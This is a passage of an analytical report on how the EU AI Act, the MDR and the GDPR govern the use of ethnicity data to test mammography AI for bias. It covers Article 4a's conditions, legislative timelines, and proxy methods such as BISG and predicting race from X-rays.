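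A strict duty would also be difficult in practice because French and German hospitals have no official ethnic categories to use. Many providers would have to get labelled data from Britain or the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that data reflect the setting where the system is used. The legislators named people under 18 in Article 9 and could have named ethnic groups too. In Article 4a, they permitted the use of sensitive data but did not require it.

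Article 10(2)(h) gives this argument less support than it first appears to, because it concerns gaps that *prevent compliance* and requires the provider to identify how to address them as well as list them. If missing ethnicity data do prevent compliance, documenting the gap does not make the product compliant. The provider has to argue instead that the product complies despite the gap, for instance because other evidence makes a serious difference between ethnic groups unlikely.

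A provider whose test data lack ethnicity has a reasonable case under Article 10 if it explains where it looked for labelled data, reviews published audits of similar products, tests its own product by age, breast density and type of machine, and sets a date for a comparison on British data that include ethnicity. A provider that writes only that ethnicity was unavailable does not, because it hasn't examined whether the missing data could hide a bias.

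The most defensible reading is therefore an intermediate one, in which a provider must examine ethnicity as a possible source of bias and explain what it did about it. The provider should also compare performance across ethnic groups if there is a plausible risk of bias and it can lawfully obtain enough data. A notified body could reasonably refuse a product whose provider had such data and chose not to make the comparison. If the data do not exist, it is much harder to read the Act as banning the product.

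### Clinical evaluation and the joint guidance

The MDR already requires some evidence about patients. The manufacturer must plan and carry out a clinical evaluation, which assesses whether clinical data support the device's claimed safety and performance. The plan must specify the intended target groups. If the manufacturer runs a clinical investigation, the protocol must discuss how well the participants represent the target population. Once the device is on the market, the manufacturer must keep collecting data on its performance.

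A notified body can use these rules to ask why a mammography product intended for all women aged 50 to 69 has been tested on very few women in their sixties. It could ask the same about ethnic minorities. But the rules on clinical evaluation do not require a comparison between ethnic groups, and a manufacturer can show good performance in the target population as a whole without one, even if performance differs greatly between those groups.

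In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published joint guidance (MDCG 2025-6) on how the AI Act and the MDR fit together. Under the guidance, the AI Act complements the MDR, so a provider must meet both. Slides from the German medical technology association BVMed (2026) similarly note that the MDR addresses the risks of medical software, but not expressly the risks specific to AI.

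This supports the view that Article 10 requires more than clinical evaluation does, but the guidance does not specify how much more. It is not binding, and it neither lists the groups to compare nor sets a maximum gap between them. It also predates the Digital Omnibus, so its dates may be outdated.

A provider can draw up one set of technical documentation for the AI Act and the MDR, and the amended Article 43 makes the AI requirements part of the notified body's MDR assessment. The body that reviews the clinical evidence will therefore also decide whether the provider has examined its data properly.

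### Draft standards on data and bias

European standards could make the duties more specific. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting several for the AI Act, including prEN 18283 on managing bias and prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of data sets. A provider that follows a standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, but only once the standard is finished and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

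A general standard is unlikely to settle how large a gap between groups is acceptable in medical imaging, because the same document has to cover recruitment software and X-rays. It can require a provider to identify the groups at risk, choose a measure and justify a threshold, but it cannot easily set a limit such as 10 points for breast screening. An earlier international report, ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), describes several fairness measures that can conflict with each other and leaves the choice to the user.

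Standards written for medical devices could go further. The Digital Omnibus instructs the Commission to request standards or similar documents that help providers comply with both the AI Act and their sector's law. For breast screening, such a document could have providers report sensitivity by age, breast density and, where available, ethnicity, and the number of cancers in each group. This would be more useful than a single pass mark because hospitals could see which groups had too few cases for the provider to assess.

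In *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (March 2026), BVMed complained that parts of the system needed to carry out the AI Act's duties were not yet operational, including national authorities and notified bodies authorised under the Act. BVMed represents companies that want lighter rules, but this part of its complaint is fair, because a provider cannot plan a large study with much confidence if nobody can tell it which comparisons the assessor will accept.

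### Research before marketing

The AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. Other EU law, including the GDPR, still applies.

Suppose a university trains a cancer-detection model on old mammograms and publishes the results. It has no duty under Article 10 to examine the data for ethnic bias, although a good journal might ask it to. If the university then runs the model on a second hospital's archive, it is still testing before marketing, so the exclusion in Article 2(8) still applies. If it uses the model's output to decide which women to recall, it is testing in real-world conditions, and the exclusion no longer applies.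 The MDR's rules on clinical investigations may apply as well.

A high-risk commercial product keeps that status when a university uses it in a study. BVMed's slides cite the relevant recital, under which AI systems outside the research exclusion remain subject to the Act even if researchers use them.

The exclusion also ends if a company takes over the university's model and sells it. Article 10 requires the product's data sets, including those the university used for training, to meet the quality criteria. The company must then explain where the data came from, although the people who collected it years earlier had no such duty. If they deleted ethnicity when they de-identified the images, the company cannot restore it. A university that hopes to license a model should therefore record which demographic attributes it had and why it removed any of them.

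### The timetable

Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* notes that the high-risk duties for products such as medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028. Under Article 111, software already on the market by then does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but the Act does not specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

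Providers have little time to collect new data before August 2028. The British test described in the first section counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after the mammogram. A provider would have had to start asking women their ethnicity in May 2025 to have data with the same follow-up by 2 August 2028. Even for two years of follow-up, it would have had to start in August 2026. Providers without demographic labels will mostly have to add them to existing records, for example by linking to another source, or find a partner that already has them.

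The Commission may also narrow the duties before they apply. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new Article 2(13), which allows limits on the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products such as medical devices. It sets two conditions:

- The sector's own law must provide equivalent or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights.
- The limit must not reduce the overall level of protection under the AI Act.

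The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Risk management and quality management are obvious candidates because the MDR already has detailed rules on both, but the duty to examine data for bias is a poor one because the MDR has no express equivalent. The Commission could argue that clinical evaluation in the target groups is equivalent, but it would have to explain how an evaluation that does not have to compare ethnic groups protects against ethnic discrimination.

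### The plan to move medical devices to Section B

The larger uncertainty comes from the Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025 to revise the MDR, which followed an evaluation that found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*). One article of the proposal would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. Under Article 2(2) of that Act, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 would then normally apply to AI in these devices. A few provisions on test environments would also apply under certain conditions. Articles 10 and 13 would not apply, and on this wording neither would the Article 4a exception for sensitive data.

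The devices would still be called "high-risk", but the Bundesärztekammer (2026), the German Medical Association, notes that they would be exempt from most of the Act's rules, including the specific requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission could restore individual requirements through delegated or implementing acts, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Providers would have to examine data for bias only if the Commission restored that requirement or if notified bodies interpreted the MDR as requiring it.

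Industry groups argue that the change avoids duplication. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of AI that helps pathologists detect cancer. The MDR already requires the manufacturer to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product, and MedTech Europe says a separate procedure for the AI would add no meaningful safety check. This is a good argument against two procedures, but the amended AI Act already lets one notified body assess both sets of requirements. The argument is less convincing on bias, because the MDR does not expressly require the examination for bias in Article 10 of the AI Act.

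The campaign group Health Action International made the opposite case in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). It warned that devices in Section B would no longer face meaningful high-risk obligations, and that copying the AI Act's requirements into the MDR would not close the gap. The first warning is slightly overstated, because a notified body would still review the clinical evidence. But the group is right that patients would lose the most explicit EU rules on bias in these products, at least until the Commission replaced them.

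Parliament already tried to make this change on 26 March 2026, when it voted by a large majority to move medical devices to Section B as part of the Digital Omnibus (Medical Device Network, 2026). An expert quoted in that report welcomed the idea but expected a "disorderly transition". The Council wanted to keep the AI Act's requirements alongside the MDR, and its position prevailed in the final agreement, according to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the MDR revision to become the main forum for settling the overlap between the two laws.

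Parliament's health committee approved that revision on 3 December 2026. The committee's text largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing and certification companies, warned about exemptions from the AI Act, which suggests that the committee kept at least some of them. The full Parliament was due to vote later in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

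The Council adopted its own position on 8 December. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband welcomed parts of it but again warned of weaker safety requirements for AI. Some of the association's members earn money from assessments, so it has an interest in keeping them strict. Still, its warning suggests that the Council may now be defending the AI Act's requirements for medical devices less firmly than it did in the spring.

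The proposal would also change how the MDR classifies medical software (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*). If a product moved down to class I and no longer needed a notified body, it would stop being high-risk under Article 6(1), even if medical devices stayed in Section A.

Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text. Until a new law takes effect, medical devices remain in Section A, and providers should prepare for August 2028. If the move to Section B takes effect before then, Article 10 may never apply directly to a mammography product.

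## Does the AI Act's exception for sensitive data settle the conflict?

The exception settles part of the conflict. Article 4a gives software companies an exception for ethnicity data that applies in every EU country, which the GDPR alone did not provide. But it covers only the company's own use of the data, and a hospital that passes ethnicity data to the company usually still needs an exception under national law. The article's limits on sharing and storage also fit poorly with outside audits and repeated testing, and the exception doesn't help where hospitals never recorded the data.

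### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

In their 2023 paper on the GDPR, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked whether EU law should have a new exception for testing AI systems. The main argument for one is that developers need ethnicity data to find out whether a system works less well for some ethnic groups, and the GDPR often prevents them from obtaining these data. Opponents can reply that stored ethnicity data may leak, and that a company might collect the data for testing and then use them for something else. They can also doubt that measuring bias will lead anyone to correct it.

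Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process special category data to detect and correct bias, if this was strictly necessary and the provider met six conditions. These conditions mostly concern security, re-use and deletion, which addresses the worries about leaks and misuse. Article 10 also requires providers to take measures against the biases they find, which partly answers the doubt about correction.

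Van Bekkum (2025) showed in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that this exception was narrow. Deployers such as hospitals could not use it, although a hospital usually knows more about its patients than the software company does. The exception also did not cover systems outside the high-risk category. Van Bekkum gives the example of Breeze, a Dutch dating app. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in 2023 that the company was both allowed and required to change its algorithm to prevent discrimination, but Article 10(5) would not have let it process users' ethnicity for that purpose.

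The Digital Omnibus deleted Article 10(5) and moved its text, almost unchanged, into the first paragraph of Article 4a. A new second paragraph extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, under the same six conditions. The bias they are looking for must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

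The second paragraph of Article 4a also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. A hospital that uses commercial mammography software may therefore test it by ethnicity, but Article 4a does not require this. The same applies to a hospital that built its own model, even if the model is not high-risk.

Recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) calls bias detection and correction a "substantial public interest" and refers to Article 9(2)(g), the GDPR exception for such interests. Article 4a is meant to be the supporting law that this exception requires. The Court of Justice could still find Article 4a disproportionate, but unless it does, companies can rely on it.

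### The joint opinion of January 2026

The Commission's draft of Article 4a was looser than the final text. It would have let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where "necessary", without the word "strictly", and let everyone else do so where "necessary and proportionate". The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) responded in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), which is separate from their opinion on the GDPR amendments. They supported the extension in principle, because a biased system can harm many more people than those whose data a company uses to test it, but they asked for tighter wording. The final text meets most of their requests.

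| What the authorities recommended | What the final text contains |
|---|---|
| Require strict necessity from everyone who uses the exception | Both paragraphs require it |
| For systems that are not high-risk, allow it only where the possible harm is serious enough | Paragraph 2 lists the kinds of harm that count, but sets no level of seriousness |
| Give examples of such systems in a recital | Recital 9 mentions tools that score applications for public permits and licences |
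| Make clear whether "may" extends the duty to look for bias | Paragraph 2 states that there is no such duty |

The EDPB and EDPS also stressed that data-protection authorities are primarily responsible for supervising processing under Article 4a. A provider of mammography software could therefore face two bodies with different priorities. The notified body might ask for a more detailed comparison between ethnic groups, and the data-protection authority might then decide that the extra ethnicity labels were not strictly necessary.

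Guidance could reduce this risk. In June 2026, Roccia reported in *A view from Brussels* that the Commission and the EDPB were preparing joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act, covering bias detection among other topics. A final version could follow by the end of the year.

### When the exception began to apply

The exception already applies, two years before the AI Act's duties on medical devices start. The earlier version, Article 10(5), was in the chapter on high-risk systems, so for medical devices it would have started with those duties. Its replacement, Article 4a, is in Chapter I, which has applied since 2 February 2025, and the amended text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute sets no separate start date for it. Article 4a therefore most naturally applies from 27 July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus that created it entered into force.

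Recital 9 instead refers to the date when the AI Act enters into application, which could mean the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Both dates have passed, so the difference matters only for data processed in the week between them.

Under the recital, the exception starts early so that providers can look for bias while they prepare for their duties. A company normally becomes a provider when it puts a system on the market or into service. Article 60, on real-world testing, also covers "prospective providers", but Article 4a does not mention them. On a strict reading, a company developing its first product could not use the exception until the product was on sale. A court would probably reject this reading because it would defeat the purpose stated in the recital, but no court has yet ruled on it.

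If medical devices move to Section B of Annex I, high-risk devices would lose the exception again. A hospital's own model might keep it, because the limits on Section B products apply only to high-risk systems.

### A company with mammograms from four hospitals

Suppose a company is developing software that finds cancer on mammograms. It buys coded images and diagnoses from four hospitals in different EU countries. As in the programme from the earlier examples, 300 of the 50,000 women at each hospital have cancer, and 15 of those 300 belong to a minority group. The company therefore has images of 1,200 women with cancer, 60 of them from the minority. Hospitals A and B have the women's ethnicity in their patient records. Hospital C can link its patients to a population register that includes country of birth. Hospital D never asked its patients about their ethnicity.

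The images and diagnoses are health data, so they also need an Article 9 exception. Article 4a covers their use in the bias test, but the company needs a different exception to train its software to find cancer. If the company cannot realistically identify the women, the coded data may not be personal data for the company under the Court's 2025 ruling, and it would need no exception. The rest of the example assumes that it could identify some of them.

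| Condition in Article 4a | What the company must do | Settled or open? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Check the alternatives before asking for ethnicity | The duty to check is settled. What counts as "effective" is open |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security | Pseudonymise the labels and block their use for other projects | Settled, though the necessary level of security will change |
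| (c) Strict access controls | Let only authorised staff see the labels, bind them to confidentiality and document access | Settled |
| (d) No transmission to, or access by, other parties | Keep the labels inside the company | Settled for selling or publishing them. Open for auditors and contractors |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a retention period and delete on time | Settled that there must be an end. Open how this works with repeated tests |
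| (f) Written reasons | Explain in its GDPR records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do | Settled |

### How strict is "strictly necessary"?

The Court of Justice has applied this test in earlier data protection cases, two of which van Bekkum uses to interpret the exception. In *Schecke* (2010), on publishing the names of people who received EU farm subsidies, the Court held that a measure is unnecessary if a less intrusive one would also be effective. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive on storing telephone and internet records, partly because the directive was not precise enough to limit the intrusion to what was strictly necessary.

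The company should therefore decide which groups and error rates it will compare before it asks for any labels. To compare sensitivity, it needs the ethnicity of the 1,200 women with cancer. To compare specificity, it could use 1,000 healthy women from the minority and 1,000 from the majority, enough to estimate a specificity of 92% to within about 2 percentage points in each group. That is 3,200 labels instead of 200,000. The hospitals would have to draw the sample of healthy women, because the company does not know who belongs to which group.

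Van Bekkum expects providers to find the test difficult, because the AI Act does not define bias and methods for preventing discrimination are still immature. This is a bigger problem for hiring software than for cancer screening, because a hiring company has to decide which differences between applicants are unfair. A missed cancer is clearly a harm to health, so a screening company can state exactly what it is looking for, which is lower sensitivity in the minority group.

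The company must also show that it could not test for bias effectively with other data. Synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records, are unlikely to be enough. Van Bekkum points out that developers need a representative sample of real sensitive data to create them, so a company may need the exception even to generate synthetic data. If the generating model was trained on very few cancers from the minority group, its artificial mammograms are weak evidence of how the software handles real ones.

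Anonymised data are a more serious alternative. If Hospital A ran the software itself and reported that the software found 12 of the minority's 15 cancers, the company could measure sensitivity there without seeing anyone's ethnicity. Condition (a) is open to interpretation, but it probably requires the company to ask for these totals first if the hospital is willing and able to provide them, because they give the same sensitivity figure as individual ethnicity labels would. To correct a gap by retraining the software, the company may still need the individual labels.

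### Does the exception cover differences in error rates?

Van Bekkum reads the 2024 exception as covering only biases in the training, validation and testing data, which would mean a provider could not use sensitive data to look for biases in the model itself. Taken literally, this would let the provider count the minority women in its data, but perhaps not compare how often its software misses cancers in these women and in others.

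This reading is too narrow under the present law, and it was doubtful even under the old one, since testing data exist to show how a system performs. The new second paragraph of Article 4a also refers to bias in general, not to particular data sets. It would be odd if a hospital could use that paragraph to compare error rates but the software's maker could not. No court has ruled on this question.

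### May the hospitals pass ethnicity to the company?

Condition (d) bars other parties from receiving or seeing the data. The better reading is that this prevents the company from passing the data on once it has them. A very strict reader might conclude that hospitals cannot send ethnicity data to the company at all, but then a company without patients of its own could hardly use the exception, because it would have to find the women and ask them directly.

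Van Bekkum leans towards this view. He suggests that a trusted third party that already holds the data could share them with a provider, and that providers may receive data from bodies that collected them lawfully, such as national statistics offices. But he is tentative, and he once describes the data received as "(anonymized)", so it is unclear whether he supports sending identifiable labels.

Even on the better reading, Article 4a does not give the company a right to obtain the data or a hospital a reason to disclose them. A hospital that merely sells images is neither the provider nor a deployer of the company's software, so it needs its own exception, which usually depends on national law. The company may therefore be able to get ethnicity data from Hospital A but not from Hospital B, although both have recorded ethnicity and the company's exception is the same in both cases.

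A hospital that does use the software is a deployer, so it could collect ethnicity under the second paragraph. But the six conditions, including the ban on sharing, would then apply to the hospital, so it could test the software and send the company the totals but not the women's labels. If the hospital had already recorded ethnicity for another lawful purpose, the ban would not stop it from disclosing those records under a different exception. This follows from the wording, but authorities have yet to confirm it.

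### May an outside auditor see the data?

An independent audit is more convincing than a company's own test, but condition (d) makes independent audits difficult. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes processors, but Article 4a uses the term "other parties", which the AI Act does not define.

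Processors presumably do not count as other parties, because otherwise the company could not store the labels with an ordinary cloud provider. The company could then give access to an auditor who works on the company's own system, follows its instructions and signs a confidentiality agreement. An auditor who chooses the method independently would probably be a controller, and the company could not give that auditor access. The exception therefore favours less independent audits, which was probably not the aim.

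Condition (d), which bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data, also contains no exception for notified bodies. Yet Annex VII of the AI Act gives a notified body full access to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary for its tasks, and the amended Article 43 applies that rule to medical devices. The specific right of access should prevail, because the legislators are unlikely to have wanted to hide the most important evidence from the notified body. Until the guidelines or a court confirm this, a cautious company could let the notified body inspect the test on the company's premises with the labels hidden.

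### How does deletion fit repeated testing?

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered "bias monitoring, detection and correction", but the final Act left out monitoring. Van Bekkum concludes that the legislators wanted to stop providers from processing sensitive data continuously throughout a system's life. Some summaries still include monitoring. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the topic as processing sensitive data "to monitor, detect and correct bias", although the Act's article does not mention monitoring.

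The new paragraph weakens part of his conclusion. Deployers use systems that are already in operation, so the exception must now allow at least some testing after release. The deletion rule still prevents anyone from building a permanent store of ethnicity labels.

A series of separate tests would be the safest solution. Suppose the company obtains labels for all 60 minority women with cancer, and its software has found 48 of the cancers. The software's sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval of 68% to 88%. The company then deletes the labels but keeps these totals. If three more screening rounds give the same result, the software will have found 192 of 240 cancers, and the interval will narrow to 74% to 85%.

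This works only as long as the software stays the same. When the company releases a new version, it will want to test that version on all the old images, but it can no longer sort the results by ethnicity unless it asks the hospitals for the labels again. The hospitals may still have them, because the company's duty to delete does not cover records that a hospital keeps for its own lawful purposes.

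Oddly, the rule also requires a company that finds and corrects a gap to delete the labels at once, while a company that finds no gap may keep them until the retention period ends because it has nothing to correct. The GDPR limits that period to what the purpose requires, so the company cannot simply choose ten years. How long it may keep the labels while waiting for the next test is open to interpretation.

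### A university that only publishes datasets

The exception does not cover a university that collects mammograms, adds ethnicity labels and publishes the dataset for others to use. Article 4a applies to providers and deployers of AI systems and models, and a dataset is neither a system nor a model. Even if the article applied, condition (d) would rule out publishing the labels. The university has to use the GDPR's research exception or anonymise the data.

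It is less certain whether a university that also trains a model can use the exception. If the AI Act's research exclusion covers the model, the university probably cannot, because the exception is part of the same Act. One could argue that the exclusion was meant to free researchers from duties, not to take away a permission, but the text does not make this distinction.

Article 4a lets a company use ethnicity data that it can obtain, but does nothing to add such data to the public datasets that most researchers share. This gap is significant because many developers train and test their models on those datasets.

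### The remaining GDPR requirements

Article 4a supplies the exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, but the company also needs a legal basis under Article 6. Van Bekkum considers legal obligation the most plausible one, because Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for bias. But for medical devices, that duty does not begin until August 2028. Until then, it would be safer for the company to rely on its legitimate interests. Article 4a does not oblige hospitals to test software, so a hospital that does so voluntarily also needs another legal basis. A public hospital will normally rely on its public task.

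The choice of legal basis affects whether patients can object. Under the GDPR, people have a right to object when an organisation relies on legitimate interests or a public task, but not when it relies on a legal obligation. A woman could therefore object to the company's test in 2027 but lose that right in late 2028. Losing it could help the audit, since van Bekkum notes that the data may become unrepresentative if too many people object. It also removes one of the few ways a patient could influence how her data is used.

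### Objections from disability and children's organisations

The European Disability Forum (EDF) represents organisations of people with disabilities, who have much to lose from both biased AI and the misuse of health data. In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes*, EDF agrees that developers must correct bias, but objects that they may now use sensitive data without people's consent. It also argues that the safeguards are weak because the organisations that want the data decide for themselves when they need it and how much to use. EDF says industry was the main force behind the change.

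The criticism of oversight is largely fair. The company needs no approval before it starts, and its written reasons stay in its own records unless an authority asks for them. The Digital Omnibus also made it harder for equality bodies to investigate, because under the AI Act they must now request documents through the market surveillance authority, which supervises products, instead of directly from the company. But strict necessity is a demanding legal standard, and data-protection authorities can investigate and fine a company that ignores it.

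Requiring consent would have a drawback too, because the software can look fairer than it is if the people who refuse differ from those who agree. The EDF briefing does not resolve this problem.

Its argument about "unpaid data extraction" is stronger for some products than for others. A company that makes sign-language software needs recordings of people's faces and movements to build the product. In a screening audit, the ethnicity label is used only to sort results into groups. Still, the company in the example paid the hospitals for the images, and the women received nothing.

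EDF also reports that Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, warned that the exception could make large-scale collection of sensitive data seem normal. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked legislators to exclude children's data from Article 4a, but the final text does not. A complete exclusion would have made it harder to test whether medical imaging software works for children.

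### Data that nobody recorded

Even with the exception, the data the company could get would vary greatly among the four hospitals. Hospitals A and B can supply ethnicity for 30 of the 60 minority women with cancer, provided that national law lets both of them share it. If the software found 24 of those 30 cancers, the 95% interval for its sensitivity in this group would run from 63% to 90%. The company would be acting lawfully, but that range is too wide to show whether its software works equally well for the minority.

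Hospital C could add country of birth, but this is a different attribute from ethnic origin. The Court of Justice has held that a single criterion cannot determine ethnic origin (case C-668/15, 2017). A woman born in Sweden to Somali parents would count as Somali in Hospital A if she described herself that way, and as Swedish-born in Hospital C. The company could report the results for Hospital C separately but could not simply add them to the others.

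Article 4a changes nothing for Hospital D's past patients. The hospital could try to contact these women, but their answers would be incomplete and possibly biased. If it uses AI software itself, it could rely on the article's second paragraph to begin asking new patients, who could decline to answer. It would have to show that asking all 50,000 women was strictly necessary, and its best argument is that asking only after a diagnosis could distort the data. If Hospital D began in January 2027 and followed each woman for two years, it would have its first usable results in January 2029, five months after the duties on medical devices begin.

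## Can a missing attribute be estimated from other data?

Software can estimate a patient's sex from a chest X-ray accurately enough for many audits, and age to within six or seven years on average. Estimates of ethnicity are much less useful, because a few wrong labels can hide or distort a gap in a small group. Hospital D in the last example never asked its patients about their ethnicity, but it has their names, addresses and mammograms. An auditor could use any of these as a proxy, a recorded or computed variable used in place of the missing attribute.

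### What each proxy measures

| Proxy | What it measures | Main weakness as a substitute for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Country of birth | Where the patient was born | Leaves out minorities born in the country |
| Postcode or deprivation index | Who lives in the area, or how poor it is | Most areas are mixed, and poverty is a different attribute |
| Name | Which groups commonly use the name | Marriage, adoption and names that several groups share |
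| Skin tone in a colour photograph | How light the skin looks in the image | Varies within every ethnic group and with the lighting |
| Prediction from the scan | Patterns that went with a recorded group in the training data | Some of the patterns come from the equipment |

Americans often estimate race or ethnicity from surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It takes the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group and adjusts it for where the person lives. If 40% of people with a patient's surname belong to a minority, and members of that minority are three times as likely as others to live in the patient's district, the odds that the patient belongs to it rise from 40:60 to 120:60, or a probability of 67%. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019)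 reports that health researchers use BISG widely. BISG also supported the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers.

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) needs official figures on race by surname and by area, which the US census supplies. France, Germany and Sweden have no such figures. An auditor there could build a similar table from country-of-birth data, but it would estimate migration background rather than race.

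Skin tone is useful for photographs of skin but irrelevant to X-rays. Researchers often estimate it from the image by computing the individual typology angle, arctan((L − 50) ÷ b) in degrees, where L is the skin's lightness and b is its position on a scale from blue to yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. For a skin-cancer model, skin tone may be a better attribute than ethnicity because it affects how a mole looks. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that a well-known audit of facial analysis software used skin type because racial categories change over time and between places.

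### Predicting race from a scan

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) showed that ordinary image models easily learn to tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Radiologists can't do this, and most researchers had assumed that software couldn't either. The preprint lists its authors alphabetically, but the 2022 journal version puts Judy Gichoya first, so later work usually cites it as Gichoya and colleagues.

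The team trained models on American scans to predict patients' self-reported race. The table gives the AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Images | Groups | AUC on the same collection | AUC on other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Asian, Black, White | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT | Black, White | 0.96 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | Black, White | 0.92 | Not tested |
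| Mammograms | Black, White | 0.84 or 0.91 (the preprint gives both) | Not tested |

They left out Hispanic patients, because hospitals had recorded that category inconsistently.

Banerjee and colleagues then looked for a simple explanation but found none. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and breast density and age together reached 0.61. A list of the patient's diagnoses did no better. A model given only one ninth of a chest X-ray, from the top of the image, was almost as accurate as one given nearly all of it. Models could still predict race from some filtered images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize as X-rays. The team concluded that differences in equipment and technique alone could not explain the results.

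Later studies give imaging technique a larger role in race prediction. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, review work in which the X-ray view contributed heavily to race prediction, and other work that predicted race from the distribution of pixel brightness, without using anatomy. *RadDiff* likewise attributes models' ability to predict race largely to cues that are not biological. This matters to auditors because a predictor that relies on how one hospital takes its X-rays may fail at another.

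### Newer tests, and the problem of small groups

Recent results for sex are good. *FairLLaVA* reports that an existing prediction tool, tested on unfamiliar X-rays, identified sex correctly in 95% of Boston images and 98% of images from PadChest, the Spanish collection. Its accuracy for race was 89% in Boston. PadChest does not record race, so race estimates for its images cannot be checked.

In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025), Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues predicted sex and race for images in Stanford's CheXpert dataset. The label "woman" was wrong for 2.7% of images, "Black" for 3.9%, "Asian" for 6.8% and "White" for 9.2%. The error rate for "Black" is low partly because only about 6% of CheXpert's patients are Black, so a program that never labelled anyone Black would be wrong only 6% of the time. If the 3.9% is split evenly between Black patients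 the predictor missed and others it wrongly labelled Black, only about two thirds of the patients labelled Black are Black.

Sutariya and Petersen report much lower AUCs for race, 0.64 on Boston images and 0.62 on Stanford's, but they measured how much demographic information is easy to extract from a model built for another purpose. They trained a model to detect disease, froze it, and then trained a small classifier to predict race from its internal encoding of the image. A predictor trained for race from the start does far better, so an auditor who needs one can't get an equally good one from an existing disease model this way.

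Being able to extract race easily from a model does not show that the model is biased, so this test cannot replace demographic labels. As Yang and colleagues point out, a model can encode race without using it in a diagnosis. In their comparison of 3,456 chest X-ray models, those that encoded more demographic information did tend to have larger gaps between groups, with a correlation of 0.71 when the attribute was race and the finding was fluid around the lungs. But a correlation across many models does not give the size of the gap in any one of them. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, also found a link between encoding and gaps. They removed most of the demographic information that a simple classifier could extract from encoded chest X-rays, and the gaps in missed disease between age groups shrank.

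All these results for race come from American hospitals and use American racial categories. No one knows how well software could distinguish women of Turkish or Moroccan descent from other women on a European mammogram, and I would not infer it from the figures for Black and White Americans.

### How wrong labels change the gap

Call the majority A and the minority B, and let sA and sB be the software's true sensitivity in each. Of the women with cancer whom the proxy labels A, a share qA really belong to A. Of those it labels B, a share qB really belong to B. If labelling errors are unrelated to whether the software finds the cancer, each measured sensitivity is a mixture:

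- measured in "A" = qA × sA + (1 − qA) × sB
- measured in "B" = qB × sB + (1 − qB) × sA

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured gap = (qA + qB − 1) × true gap

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this result in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*. One application is to data from survey respondents who conceal their group.

Suppose the software's true sensitivity is 85% for the majority and 70% for the minority. Suppose also that 97% of the cancer patients assigned to the majority belong to it (qA = 0.97), and 60% of those assigned to the minority belong to it (qB = 0.60). The software then appears to find 84.6% of cancers in the majority and 76% in the minority. The measured gap is about 8.6 points instead of 15, because the assignment errors multiply the true gap by 0.97 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.57.

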